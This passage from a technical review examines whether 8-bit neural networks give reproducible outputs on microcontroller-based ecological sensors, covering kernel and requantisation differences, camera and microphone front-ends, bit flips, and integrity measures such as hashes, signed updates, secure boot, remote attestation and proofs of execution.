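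The AudioMoth and the development board used in TinyChirp both have Arm Cortex-M processors, for which Arm provides a library of fast kernels. Arm's documentation, *CMSIS NN*, states that the library's results are identical to those of TensorFlow Lite's reference kernels. It also states that the desktop reference kernels sometimes differ from those in TensorFlow Lite Micro, the version for microcontrollers, and that Arm follows the microcontroller version when they do. An engineer who checks a device against the reference kernels therefore has to specify which version was used.

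Chip designers face the same choice when they build requantisation into hardware. *ZTA-Q* (2026) describes an open-source accelerator that stores M as a 16-bit integer and rounds in two stages to follow TensorFlow Lite. Its designers found that small deviations accumulated through the network unless they kept both stages.

### Two studies of larger processors

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether an 8-bit model gives the same outputs on every device. They used Raspberry Pi computers, desktop processors and large accelerators, which have far more memory than a microcontroller and run different kernels. Their explanations are useful for ecological sensors, but their percentages don't apply to them.

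Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pi boards with three types of Arm processor and hashed the outputs for 1,000 images. They used ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running models. With its default kernels, all four boards produced the same bytes, both in floating point and in 8 bits. When they switched the newest board to another kernel library, XNNPACK, its floating-point outputs changed for every image, although the predicted class never did. Its 8-bit outputs stayed the same.

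To find out why, they compared the two libraries layer by layer. In floating point, the results differed after the first convolution. When they rounded only the network's input to 8-bit values, the outputs of the first convolution matched exactly, but those of the second did not. Rounding before every convolution and dense layer made all the results match. They think the rounding steps make the runtime use integer kernels, whose sums are exact.

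They repeated the test on a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Raspberry Pi 5 with TensorFlow Lite and two larger networks, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2. Only the Pi 5 has an instruction that multiplies and adds four pairs of 8-bit numbers at once. ResNet50V2 ran five times as fast in 8 bits as in floating point on the Pi 5 but no faster on the Pi 4, so the boards were probably using different kernels. Even so, the boards' outputs were byte-identical for all 500 test images. For 50 of these images, the researchers also compared every intermediate value they could read, including the 32-bit sums, and found no differences.

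*Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026) reports a less reassuring result. Shin ran one 8-bit ResNet-50 file, with the same quantization scales, on several devices and counted how often the devices predicted the same class for 1,000 images.

| Devices compared | Same integer kernel | Same class, floating point | Same class, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson main processor and Raspberry Pi 5 | Yes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
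| i.MX8M Nano and Raspberry Pi 5 | No | 1,000 | 965 |
| i.MX8M Nano and Intel Core i9 | No | 1,000 | 961 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 and Intel Core i9 | No | 1,000 | 958 |
| Jetson graphics processor and its main processor | No | 1,000 | 961 |

Devices that shared an integer kernel agreed on every image, while the others disagreed on about 4%. Accuracy hardly differed between devices. The Jetson's GPU classified 76.2% of images correctly and its CPU 75.0%, although they disagreed on 39 images. In a related test, 30 repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical outputs, so the differences come from the devices' software and hardware rather than random noise.

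The floating-point results are compatible because Shin compared predicted classes, while the other study compared bytes. Tiny differences in floating-point scores can change every byte without changing the predicted class.

Most of the disagreement about 8-bit models disappears if we separate how the kernel adds up products from how it requantises the sums. The Raspberry Pi 4 and 5 added up their products in different ways, but integer sums don't depend on the order. Both boards' kernels came from XNNPACK and evidently requantised the sums in the same way. Shin attributes the differences between devices to requantisation. If that is right, two devices that use different instructions can still give the same outputs, provided they round in the same way.

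Both studies used ONNX Runtime to compare the Cortex-A53 in the i.MX8M Nano with the Cortex-A76 in the Raspberry Pi 5, but their results conflict. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found byte-identical outputs, whereas Shin found 35 predictions that differed. The networks may explain part of this, since ResNet-50 has many more places where a rounding difference can arise than the small 12-layer classifier.

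The versions of ONNX Runtime also differed. Shin used 1.17.1 on one processor and 1.28.0 on the other, while the other study used 1.26 and 1.21. Shin argues that the version can't be the cause, because the pair that agreed perfectly also ran two different versions. But neither of those was 1.17.1, so something specific to that version could still be the cause. Shin also didn't examine the kernels' code. We can conclude only that "the same file on ONNX Runtime" is too vague a description to guarantee the same outputs.

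Clipping could also explain the results of the comparisons with the Intel processor. That chip lacks the newer instruction that adds in 32 bits, so some of its sums may have been clipped at 32,767 before requantisation. An experiment with different scales is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The experiment builds on *The Integer Alibi* (2026), which compared two sets of 8-bit kernels for language models on a graphics processor. Each set reproduced its own results, but the two sets' results differed. The integer sums were exact, so the likely cause was the floating-point multiplications by the scales. Multiplying by a power of two normally needs no rounding, and according to Shin, changing the scales to powers of two made the two sets agree.

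When Shin tried this remedy on the Raspberry Pi 5 and the Intel processor, agreement fell from 958 images to 919 with each scale rounded to the nearest power of two, and to 869 with each scale rounded up. According to Shin, the coarser scales made the differences in requantisation larger. Clipping would also explain why the remedy failed, because better scales can't correct a sum that is already wrong.

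### An accelerator that ignored the supplied scales

Accelerators can change a model much more drastically, because the manufacturer's software translates the file before the chip runs it. Shin submitted an 8-bit ResNet-50 to Qualcomm's service for its Hexagon accelerator. The software compiled, timed and ran the model without an error message, but it ignored the scales in the file, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%.

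The same file was 75.3% accurate on a desktop processor, and an unquantised version was 74.5% accurate on the accelerator, so neither the file nor the chip was faulty by itself. The model was 73.5% accurate when Shin quantised it with Qualcomm's own tool. The compiler from another manufacturer, DEEPX, rejected the same kind of file with an error, which is less convenient but safer because it prevents the model from being deployed.

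A hash would not have revealed the problem with the Hexagon accelerator, because the submitted file was intact. An accuracy of half a percent is easy to notice in any test with labelled images, but a smaller error of the same kind could be mistaken for ordinary quantisation loss. Some ecological sensors, including the bumblebee monitor described earlier, already use accelerators, although there is no evidence that their tools ignore scales.

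Software can also use different kernels from the ones an engineer requested, without warning. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra requested XNNPACK, ONNX Runtime accepted the request but used its default kernels. They noticed because they had recorded which kernels each run used, and they excluded those runs from their evidence. Similarly, a missing library caused Shin's model to run on the main processor instead of the graphics processor, where it took 11.83 milliseconds instead of 0.41. A settings file that names a kernel library is therefore weak evidence that the device used it.

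### A microcontroller that matched, and a desktop test that did not

The most relevant test for small sensors used the ESP32-S3, the chip in the insect camera described earlier. Yadav (2026), in *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?*, trained networks to sort photographs into six types of scene, such as forest or living room. The main network has 417,894 parameters. Yadav ran the same 8-bit model file on the chip and on a desktop computer, where it used TensorFlow Lite's reference kernels, and required every output to match exactly.

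On 20 photographs, all 120 scores matched, but 111 of them were at −128 or 127, the ends of the 8-bit range. Quite different calculations can produce the same extreme scores when the network is almost certain of its answer, so Yadav also compared the values just before the softmax. None of these was at a limit, and all 120 matched. For one photograph, Yadav compared a checksum of each of the network's 52 convolutional layers, and these matched too.

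On the desktop computer, TensorFlow Lite runs most of a network with faster kernels by default, and these did not reproduce the reference results. The reference kernels classified 265 of 300 test photographs correctly, and the default kernels classified 262. Six predictions changed, three of them where two classes tied for the highest score. For 65 photographs, the scores differed by more than one step.

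In this case the device matched the reference and the desktop test did not, although developers usually suspect the device when the two disagree. Yadav had used the default desktop kernels to measure the accuracy of every 8-bit model in the study, so the recorded accuracies came from a calculation that the ESP32-S3 does not perform.

When Yadav rescored 430 models with the reference kernels, accuracy changed by a negligible 0.009 percentage points on average. But individual models classified up to 8 more or 13 fewer photographs correctly, out of about 300, so someone who deploys a single model can't ignore the difference.

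The ESP32-S3 matched only after Yadav corrected one of the manufacturer's fast kernels, for depthwise convolutions, which wrote past the end of the memory reserved for it and crashed the board. Yadav later found that a newer release no longer had the fault. The description of the change that fixed it doesn't mention the problem, so someone reading the release history would not know that the older version was unsafe for this model.

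Yadav then tested the newer kernels on layer shapes that the deployed models don't use, and found three more faults. One affects max-pooling, which TinyChirp's spectrogram network uses. If the number of channels leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 8, the kernel ignores the lower limit of an activation function merged into the layer. TinyChirp's first pooling layer has four channels, so its shape is affected, but its outputs would be wrong only if the converter had merged an activation function into that layer.

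The second board in the study uses the RP2040, a cheaper microcontroller without special instructions for neural networks. Its results matched the reference at every layer until the network averaged each channel over the whole image, and differed from that step on. Yadav did not find the cause.

The smallest network, with about 61,000 parameters, was affected most. All six scores were right for only 5 of the 20 photographs, and the predicted class changed for two. The largest difference was 16 steps, or about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The outputs still looked normal, because the scores added up to 1 and the most probable class was usually the same.

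DrongoNet-Micro and TinyChirp's network for raw sound also average each channel before their final layers. Nobody seems to have checked whether they have the same problem on an RP2040. If they do, it could matter for DrongoNet-Micro, because about 7% of its test clips score within 0.05 of its threshold.

*ML-EXRAY* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) had reported faults in the same two kinds of operation five years earlier, using a tool that records the output of each layer on a phone and compares it with a trusted version. TensorFlow Lite's fast kernel for depthwise convolution made one quantised network give useless answers, while the reference kernel worked. In another network, average pooling reduced accuracy to 0% even with the reference kernels. A device's output can therefore match the reference and still be wrong.

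Yadav's exact match is strong evidence for the files and boards tested, but Yadav used only one board of each kind, and most comparisons used 20 photographs or fewer. A different network could use a kernel or layer shape that Yadav did not check.

Conversely, equivalent models can have different hashes. In the study, Yadav converted one set of trained weights 13 times and got 13 different files, all with the same accuracy. Some differed in length by eight bytes because of the names given to intermediate results. An engineer who rebuilds a file from the original weights can't expect to reproduce its hash, even with the same converter.

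### How cameras and image processing change the input

A device whose kernels are correct can still give the wrong answer if the network's input is wrong. The front-end, which prepares that input, is usually not in the model file, so a developer has to rewrite it for the device. Qiu and colleagues introduced common mistakes into image classifiers on phones, one at a time, and measured the loss in accuracy.

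| Change to the input | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Different method of resizing | 1–3% |
| Red and blue channels swapped | 7–19% |
| Pixel values scaled to 0–1 instead of −1 to 1 | up to 20% |
| Image rotated by 90 degrees | 21–39% |

None of these mistakes causes an error message. With the wrong scaling, for example, the network receives something like a washed-out photograph but still recognises some objects, so a developer who tries a few pictures may conclude that the system works.

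Even a small change in how images are prepared can affect accuracy more than quantisation does. In Shin's study, resizing and cropping the images differently changed accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, while quantisation lowered it by 0.12. An evaluation that reports the quantised model's accuracy to a tenth of a point but doesn't describe how it resized and cropped the images omits the step that had the larger effect in that study.

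The camera adds further variation. For *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues mounted five phones in front of a screen in a darkened room. The phones photographed the same pictures from the same angles, and a single MobileNetV2 classified the photographs. Accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%. But for 14% to 17% of the images, the model classified at least one phone's photograph correctly and another's incorrectly.

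The researchers then changed one step at a time to find the cause. When they converted the same raw photographs with two different image-processing programs, the model classified 14.1% of the images correctly in one version and incorrectly in the other. Changing the file format had this effect on 9.7% of images, and changing the level of JPEG compression had it on 7.6%.

In a separate test, five other phones classified the same stored image files, and only 0.64% of results varied. This variation probably came from how the phones decoded JPEG files, because it disappeared with PNG files, which preserve every pixel. The processors and operating systems had no measurable effect. The experiment used only a few types of phone, so it doesn't contradict the later studies of 8-bit kernels, but it suggests that differences between cameras can matter far more than differences in arithmetic.

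Even a single device can give different outputs for the same scene. Cidon and colleagues photographed a water bottle twice with one phone, seconds apart and without touching the phone. The classifier labelled one photograph a water bottle and the other a bubble. An insect camera's detections can therefore differ even if the firmware, the flower and the insect are the same. Engineers have to measure this variation before they attribute a difference between two cameras to the model.

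### How sound changes before it reaches the network

Audio front-ends can go wrong in similar ways. Qiu and colleagues found that incorrectly scaling a spectrogram greatly reduced the accuracy of speech-command models. One easy mistake is to take logarithms to base 10 on the device when training used natural logarithms. Every value is then too small by a factor of 2.3, but the spectrogram still has the right shape and its loudest parts still have the highest values.

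Developers have good reason to rewrite the front-end, which can take more time and energy than the network. For PolyChirp, Duboisset and colleagues designed a smaller spectrogram, using a shorter window at fewer positions and half as many frequency bands. It contains 99 by 40 numbers instead of TinyChirp's 184 by 80, and needs only a fifth to a quarter of the computation on a device. The change does no harm there because they trained networks specifically for it. An engineer can't reduce computation the same way by replacing the front-end of a finished detector, because its network was trained on a different spectrogram.

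Most of the saving comes from settings that aren't stored in the model file. The reduced spectrogram covers only 2,500 to 8,000 Hz, while TinyChirp's starts at 80 Hz. If a developer kept the 40 bands but set the lower limit to 80 Hz by mistake, a common mel-scale formula would put the centre of the twentieth band near 1,800 Hz instead of 4,500 Hz. A bird's song would then appear in different bands from those in which the network was trained to detect it.

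A mismatched sampling rate causes another kind of error. Zabidi and colleagues designed DrongoNet for three seconds of sound at 16,000 samples per second, or 48,000 samples. If a recorder supplies 48,000 samples taken at 32,000 per second, they cover only a second and a half. The network then processes a 6,000 Hz song as if it were a 3,000 Hz song at half the speed.

The same model file can give different outputs on devices that convert audio to a lower sample rate in different ways. A developer might reduce 48,000 samples per second to 16,000 by keeping every third one. But 16,000 samples per second can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 Hz, and any higher sound left in the recording appears at a false frequency. An insect calling at 10,000 Hz would appear at 6,000 Hz, possibly overlapping a bird's song. A proper resampler removes the high frequencies first. If the training software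 did this and the device does not, the detector will receive false frequencies in the field that were absent from its test.

Gain has a simpler effect. If the amplifier multiplies the sound by g, its power grows by a factor of g², and each value in the log-mel spectrogram becomes

log(g²P) = log P + 2 log g

where P is the original power in that band. Doubling the gain therefore adds about 1.39 to every value, if the front-end uses natural logarithms. Subtracting the average from each spectrogram would remove this constant, but it can't restore loud sounds that the stronger amplifier has clipped, or quiet ones that a weaker amplifier has lost in its own noise.

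TinyChirp's first filter measures the power above 7,000 Hz, so the gain also affects which clips pass it. Halving the gain cuts the measured power to a quarter, so the filter could reject distant songs that would have passed in the test. The network can't correct this, because it never receives those clips.

Differences between microphones are harder to correct because they can vary with frequency. If one microphone is less sensitive than another at 7,000 Hz but equally sensitive at 3,000 Hz, its spectrogram will have lower values only at 7,000 Hz. Increasing the gain raises the values at all frequencies, so correcting those at 7,000 Hz would make those at 3,000 Hz too high.

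Differences in microphone hardware may have a large effect on a classifier's accuracy. *Bird Detector ESP32*, by Marangoni, describes a classifier that separates birds from background noise on the ESP32, an earlier relative of the ESP32-S3. It was trained on about 27 hours of sound from parks and gardens in the Netherlands. In deployment, it was 82% accurate with custom electronics for the microphone input and 64% accurate with a common MEMS microphone, which is tiny and built on a silicon chip. Marangoni warns that performance in deployment differs from the figures on Edge Impulse, the platform that hosts the project.

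The project page doesn't give the number of clips Marangoni tested or specify whether both microphones recorded the same birds, so the 18-point gap is only a rough indication of the microphone's effect. But the gap is much larger than the losses from quantisation in the bird detectors discussed earlier. Switching microphones could therefore reduce performance far more than failing to match the model's arithmetic bit for bit.

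Training can make a network less sensitive to such differences. Cidon and colleagues retrained their classifier on pairs of photographs of the same object from two phones, rewarding similar outputs for both. The share of images it got right on one phone but wrong on the other was 3.9%, compared with 7.2% after ordinary retraining. With only ten photographs per class from the second phone, the share was 4.2%. Bird researchers could try the same approach by playing some training clips to the microphone they plan to deploy, inside its weatherproof case, and adding the recordings to the training data.

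## What can change in the field, and how a device can prove which bytes it holds

Updates, faults, new settings and people can all change what a recorder runs after installation. A team can therefore test the complete firmware build on the recorder, with the right kernels and microphone, and still not know what the recorder will be running three months later.

### How a deployed model changes

If the battery runs out while a recorder is writing a new DrongoNet-Micro file over the old one, the flash holds the beginning of the new file and the end of the old one. If both versions have the same layers, the mixture may load and run without an error, using some weights from each network. An update can also install a new model but leave the old front-end in place, so the network receives the wrong kind of spectrogram.

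Some recorders may miss an update. Suppose a team with 40 recorders raises DrongoNet-Micro's threshold from 0.35 to 0.40, but ten recorders keep the old value. By the earlier calculation, those ten will save 25.8% of clips and the other thirty 21.3%. Someone comparing the sites would find 21% more saved clips per recorder at the sites that missed the update, and might conclude that those sites have more birds. *TinyMLOps* (2022), an overview of practical problems in running models on small devices, says a mixed fleet may need several versions of each model anyway, because devices support different operations and number formats. It recommends recording how the versions are related and which optimisations each one has had.

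A sensor's settings can change separately from its model. *Animal-Borne Adaptive Acoustic Monitoring* (Jean, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder for animal collars that reads its settings from a text file on the memory card. The file sets the microphone gain and the loudness that triggers a recording, and can change almost every setting partway through a deployment. Anyone who swaps the card can therefore change the recorder's behaviour without changing its firmware.

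Constant writing also wears out a microcontroller's storage and eventually makes it unusable, according to *Intelligence at the Extreme Edge* (2022), a survey of models that developers can change after deployment. This mainly affects devices that keep saving new versions of a model.

Finally, someone may replace the model on purpose. A landowner who would lose a building permit if a protected bird were found on the site could install a model that ignores the bird's song. An AudioMoth accepts new firmware over USB, so this would take only a cable and a few minutes of unsupervised access to the recorder.

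### What one flipped bit does

Heat, ageing or a voltage drop during writing can turn a stored 0 into a 1. The effect on a weight depends on which bit changes. In a signed 8-bit integer, the top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The weight of 63 in the quantisation example is 00111111 in binary. Flipping its top bit gives 10111111, which is −128 + 63 = −65. At that filter's scale of 0.005, the weight changes from 0.315 to −0.325.

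The weight's input was 66 steps above zero, so the filter's total falls by 128 × 66 = 8,448, from 3,667 to −4,781. Requantisation gives −48, which ReLU replaces with 0, so the filter now outputs 0 for this input instead of 0.37. If the lowest bit had flipped instead, the weight would have become 62 and the output 0.36.

A convolution uses the same weight at every position in the spectrogram, so a fault in one weight of DrongoNet-Micro's first layer could affect all 2,944 outputs of a filter for every clip. Many of the file's roughly 50,000 bits could probably flip without changing any decisions, but a team can't tell from a distance whether a fault in its sensor affects decisions.

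### A recorder that is meant to change

The collar recorder that Jean and colleagues built is designed to change what it saves as it detects more sounds, keeping new ones and discarding those it has detected often. A fixed 24 kB network turns each second of sound into 16 numbers, and similar sounds get similar numbers. The firmware keeps a list of cluster centres that represent the sounds detected so far, and each centre has a weight w that grows as more sounds are assigned to it.

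A new sound counts as redundant if its distance from any centre is less than

t√w

where t is a fixed setting. The firmware then merges the sound into the centre. If no centre is close enough, the sound counts as new and becomes a centre itself, replacing the oldest one. The recorder saves a clip if a large enough share of its one-second segments are new.

For example, with t = 1, a centre with a weight of 1 covers everything within a distance of 1, and a centre with a weight of 9 covers everything within 3. A sound at a distance of 2 would count as new early in the deployment and redundant later, although the network, code and settings have not changed. In simulations, the filter kept 80–85% of rare sounds and 3–10% of frequent ones. The prototypes that Jean and colleagues put on caribou, an elephant and a bighorn sheep recorded on a fixed schedule, so those deployments did not test the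 filter.

A hash works for the 24 kB network, which never changes. It works less well for the list of centres, because the laboratory has no correct value to compare it with. To calculate one, the laboratory would have to replay every sound in order, and the recorder has discarded most of them. The recorder could instead log the 16 numbers for each second. At one byte per number, that is 1.4 MB a day, compared with 2.8 GB for the sound at 16,000 samples per second. The laboratory could then recalculate the list and check that the filter had followed its rule.

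Other devices retrain the network on local data. This changes the weights too, so the published score describes only the network the device started with.

### Checksums and hashes

The simplest defence is a checksum, a short number that a program calculates from a file and compares with a stored value. The common CRC-32 checksum takes four bytes, detects every single-bit error and misses random damage about once in 4.3 billion cases. A recorder that checks its model at each start would detect a half-written file or a flipped bit, and could load a spare copy.

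A checksum doesn't protect against deliberate tampering, because anyone can adjust a few unimportant bytes in a different file until its checksum matches. Nobody can feasibly do this with a SHA-256 hash. Hashes also help identify versions. If all 40 recorders in the example reported a hash of their firmware and settings, the ten that missed the update would report different hashes from the rest.

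A hash shows that something has changed but not how much the change matters, because one flipped bit and an entirely new network both produce a hash unrelated to the original. The hash also covers only the copy of the weights that the device reads to compute it. If the firmware copies the weights from flash to SRAM before running the network, a hash of the flash won't detect a fault in SRAM.

### Signed updates

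A digital signature lets a recorder reject an update from an unknown source. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has designed a format for signed updates called SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things). *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices* (2021) describes how a developer builds the new software, writes its hash and other details into a small file called a manifest, signs the manifest, and sends both the software and the manifest to the device through a server.

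*A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) describes how the device next checks the signature, checks that the update is for this type of device, fetches the files, installs them and verifies the result. The manifest also has a sequence number, which lets the device refuse an older version. Otherwise, an attacker could reinstall an old build with a genuine signature and a known fault.

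SUIT has several features that are useful for ecological sensors. A device can keep two firmware slots and write an update to the one not in use, so the working version stays intact if the battery dies during the update. A manifest can list the model, the front-end and the settings as separate components that must change together, which would prevent a new model from running on spectrograms made by an old front-end. Developers can also bundle the manifest and the files on a memory card, so a recorder doesn't need a radio to receive a signed update.

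RIOT-ML, a toolkit for running models on small devices, includes SUIT. According to *TinyML Security* (2024), the network software, update code and cryptography together need about 55 kB of storage. That is roughly a fifth of the AudioMoth's flash and nearly nine times the size of DrongoNet-Micro. The IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* page lists the manifest format as approved and waiting for publication, along with a format for devices to report securely whether an update succeeded.

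A signature shows who approved an update, but not whether the model is any good, and a developer can sign the wrong file by mistake. It also protects the model only at installation, so a bit that flips a week later goes unnoticed unless something checks the model again.

### Secure boot

Secure boot repeats the check every time the device starts. A small program called the bootloader runs first, verifies the firmware's signature and hash, and starts the firmware only if both are correct. Checking a signature takes a lot of computation for a small chip, so Moran and colleagues allow the bootloader to do one full check, compute a message authentication code (MAC), and check only the MAC at later starts. A MAC is a short value that depends on the data and a secret key, so this method is safe only if no other software can read the key.

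The bootloader has to be in memory that the rest of the firmware can't rewrite, since otherwise an attacker could replace it. Secure boot runs its check only at startup, so a recorder that runs for three months without restarting is checked once. Restarting it daily would keep the checks no more than a day apart, but each restart would lose a few seconds of sound.

When secure boot finds a problem, the recorder stops or falls back to an older version. The team doesn't find out until someone visits, because from a distance a recorder that won't start looks the same as one with a flat battery.

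### Remote attestation

Remote attestation gives the laboratory evidence it can check from a distance. With a signature, the exchange works like this:

1. The laboratory sends the recorder a challenge c, a random number it has never used before.
2. Protected code on the recorder calculates h, the hash of the firmware build.
3. The same code signs c and h together with a secret key.
4. The recorder sends back h and the signature.
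5. The laboratory checks the signature with the public key and compares h with the hash of the build it approved.

The challenge c prevents a recorder from sending an old answer. If c were always the same, altered firmware could store one genuine reply and repeat it for years.

The exchange proves little if ordinary firmware performs steps 2 and 3, because altered firmware can send the 32 bytes that the laboratory expects, or hash a stored copy of the original DrongoNet-Micro file while running another model. The copy would occupy only 6.26 kB of the AudioMoth's 256 kB of flash. Signing doesn't help if the key is in ordinary memory, because the altered firmware can read the key and sign the false answer.

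The recorder therefore needs a root of trust, a small protected part that measures the rest and holds the key. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) describes SMART, an early design for simple chips. Its measuring code is stored in read-only memory, is the only code that can read the key, and cannot be interrupted. If it could be interrupted, malware could move into a part of memory that had already been checked.

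Blocking interruptions is awkward for a device that has to keep listening. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon (2026), in *SMARM+*, tested an alternative that divides the memory into blocks, measures them in a secret random order and allows interruptions between blocks. Malware can still move, but it doesn't know which block comes next. If there are n blocks, each measurement has a 1 in n chance of finding it, so it escapes a full round with probability

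(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.37

for large n. That is a poor result for one round, but after seven rounds the chance of escaping is below 0.1%.

A test task that had to run at regular intervals kept its normal rate with blocks of up to 1,024 bytes, but ran only about 30% as often with blocks of 4,096 bytes. On a recorder, such a task might move sound out of a buffer before new samples overwrite it.

### Proof of execution: VECODI

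Attestation shows which software a device holds, but not that a particular detection came from that software. A proof of execution shows both, because it is signed evidence that a certain piece of code ran to completion and produced a certain output. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, built such a system for neural networks on microcontrollers.

VECODI relies on TrustZone-M, a feature of newer Arm microcontrollers that divides the chip into a Secure World and a Normal World. Software in the Normal World can't read or change secure memory, and can call secure code only at fixed entry points. VECODI's 76 kB network doesn't fit into the 64 kB of secure memory on its board, so the whole classifier can't run in the Secure World. Running it there would also put a large library of neural-network code next to the secret keys, where a single bug could expose them.

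Phone-class processors can more conveniently run the classifier in a protected virtual machine, but microcontrollers don't have the hardware for virtual machines. *GUARANTEE* (Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2024) used a newer Arm design to run an entire image classifier and its operating system this way. In a simulator, this took 1.7 times as many instructions as an ordinary virtual machine.

VECODI instead leaves the classifier in Normal World memory and has the Secure World put a temporary barrier around it:

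1. Before deployment, the owner stores a hash of the classifier's code and model in the Secure World. The code includes the routine that reads the sensor.
2. When the device prepares the classifier, the Secure World hashes the code and model again. If the hashes match, it blocks all other software from changing them.
3. When a signed request arrives, the Secure World checks it, turns off interrupts and starts the classifier at its approved entry point. The classifier reads the sensor, runs the network and returns a result.
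4. The Secure World wipes the classifier's temporary memory and restores the barrier. It then signs the result together with the identities of the code and model and a counter from the request.

The person who checks the proof needs the result and the signature, but not the sensor data. This design was meant to protect privacy, and it would also suit a recorder that can't send its audio. VECODI is also meant to keep the model secret, so it can store part of the network encrypted and limit how often anyone may run it.

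On a 110 MHz chip, one inference took 1,160.93 milliseconds without the barrier and 1,161.76 with it, a difference of 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%. The signature takes another 230 milliseconds. Kiri and colleagues leave it out of the overhead because any system that authenticates its results has to sign them. An ordinary recorder doesn't sign anything, so for an ecologist the increase would be about 20%. Kiri and colleagues suggest that one run could process several inputs and sign the results together. With ten clips per signature, the increase would fall to about 2%.

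VECODI adds 1,523 lines of code to the Secure World, compared with 34,865 if the classifier ran there. Less code means fewer places for a dangerous bug, and this code stays the same when the owner changes the network or the sensor. But the count covers only VECODI's own four functions. It apparently excludes Trusted Firmware-M, an existing package that they run on and that provides the cryptography, so users have to trust more than 1,523 lines.

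Two features would cause trouble on a recorder that listens continuously. The first is that interrupts stay off for the whole inference. At 16,000 samples per second, 37 kB of new sound arrives in that time, and the recorder would lose it unless the hardware could fill a buffer without the processor. Kiri and colleagues propose an extension that allows interrupts, but have not built it. The second is that each run needs a signed request from an authorised user, and nobody is on site to send one every three seconds. A team could sign thousands of requests in advance and store them on the device, but altered firmware could then choose when to use them, so a proof would no longer show when the recording took place.

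The most serious limitation for field use is physical attack, because anyone who walks past can reach a sensor strapped to a tree, unlike a device in a locked factory. VECODI protects the encrypted layers from someone who copies the flash, but its security claims exclude attackers who modify the hardware, measure its power use to extract keys, or disturb the chip so that it skips an instruction. Researchers have already used this last method against TrustZone-M, in work that Kiri and colleagues cite.

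An attacker may be able to mislead the recorder without opening it, by covering the microphone or playing a recording of a rare bird next to it. The recorder would still produce a valid proof. *TinyMLOps* notes that verified computation in general confirms that the right model produced the result, but the input may be forged and the model may be wrong.

### Chips without protected hardware

VECODI, as published, cannot run on the AudioMoth, the TinyChirp board or the insect camera. The first two use the Cortex-M4, an older Arm design without TrustZone-M, and the camera's ESP32-S3 is not an Arm chip.

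A separate security chip would protect the key from being copied, but it can't read the processor's memory, so it would sign whatever hash the firmware sent it. A locked bootloader could avoid this if the processor lets it hide a key until the next restart. It could hash the firmware, sign the result and hide the key before starting the firmware. This would show what the recorder held when it started, but not what happened afterwards.

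A root of trust needs little extra circuitry. When Carpent and colleagues added one to a very simple processor, it needed 13–14% more logic and about 5 kB of read-only memory. But only a chip manufacturer can make this change, so a biologist has to choose a suitable chip before building the recorder.

For existing devices, researchers have proposed attestation that uses only software and relies on timing. The laboratory sends a challenge, and the device computes a checksum over its memory in an order that depends on the challenge. Altered firmware can still produce the correct checksum by keeping a copy of the original and redirecting each read to it, but the extra instructions slow it down. If unaltered firmware takes 1 second and redirection adds 5%, a checksum that arrives 50 milliseconds late is suspicious.

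This reasoning holds only if the laboratory knows the exact chip and clock speed and is sure that nobody can write a faster checksum routine. The device must also get no help from a faster computer, which could calculate the answer from a copy of the memory, since there is no secret key. The delay on the link must be negligible or constant, which according to Carpent and colleagues means that the verifier must be in direct contact with the device. A long-range radio network, where a message can wait for seconds or hours, would hide a 50-millisecond delay. A visitor with a USB cable could run the test, but could just as easily reinstall the firmware.

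### What a daily attestation costs

Suppose a recorder proves once a day which model it holds and sends the proof over LoRaWAN, a long-range, low-power radio network. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon took 481 milliseconds to measure 512 kB, a size inferred from their storage figures, on the same kind of 110 MHz processor as VECODI. At that rate, hashing the 6.26 kB DrongoNet-Micro file would take about 6 milliseconds, and hashing 256 kB of flash would take about 240 milliseconds. Signing the proof would take another 230 milliseconds, as in VECODI.

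The 32-byte hash and a common type of 64-byte signature total 96 bytes. In Europe, LoRaWAN limits a message to 51 bytes of data at its slowest rates, which have the longest range, and to a little over 200 at its fastest. At worst, the proof therefore needs two messages that each take about 2.8 seconds to send. At the slowest rate in the United States, the limit is 11 bytes, so the proof needs nine messages.

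The energy estimates in the table are based on assumed power draws of 18 milliwatts for the processor, the same as the TinyChirp board drew while classifying, and 100 milliwatts for the radio while sending.

| Task | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the 6.26 kB model | 6 ms | 0.1 mJ |
| Hash 256 kB of flash | 240 ms | 4 mJ |
| Make one signature | 230 ms | 4 mJ |
| Send 96 bytes at Europe's slowest rate | 5.6 s | 560 mJ |
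| Classify one clip with TinyChirp | 2.4 s | 42.5 mJ |
| Classify a full day of clips | 19 h | 1,224,000 mJ |

Sending the proof uses more than 60 times as much energy as hashing the flash and signing the result. Even so, the whole procedure uses less energy than classifying 14 clips, and about 0.05% of what the recorder would need to classify every clip in a day. Even if these estimates were wrong by a factor of ten, computation and radio would use too little energy to prevent a daily check. Most current recorders, however, lack protected hardware.

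The laboratory already knows the correct hash, so the recorder can shorten its message by sending only the signature, or a 32-byte MAC that fits in one European message. But a MAC requires the laboratory to have the same secret key as the recorder. The laboratory could then forge the evidence, so a MAC would not convince a regulator or a rival team. The laboratory can send tomorrow's challenge in its reply to today's proof, so the challenge doesn't need a separate exchange.

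Proving every result by signing each of the 28,800 daily clips separately would take 1.8 hours of computation a day and increase the energy used for classification by about 10%, which some teams might accept. The recorder could not send all the signatures, because most European LoRaWAN channels limit a device to transmitting 1% of the time, which allows only about 300 of the slowest messages a day. It would have to store the signatures on its card, where they would take up 1.8 MB a day.

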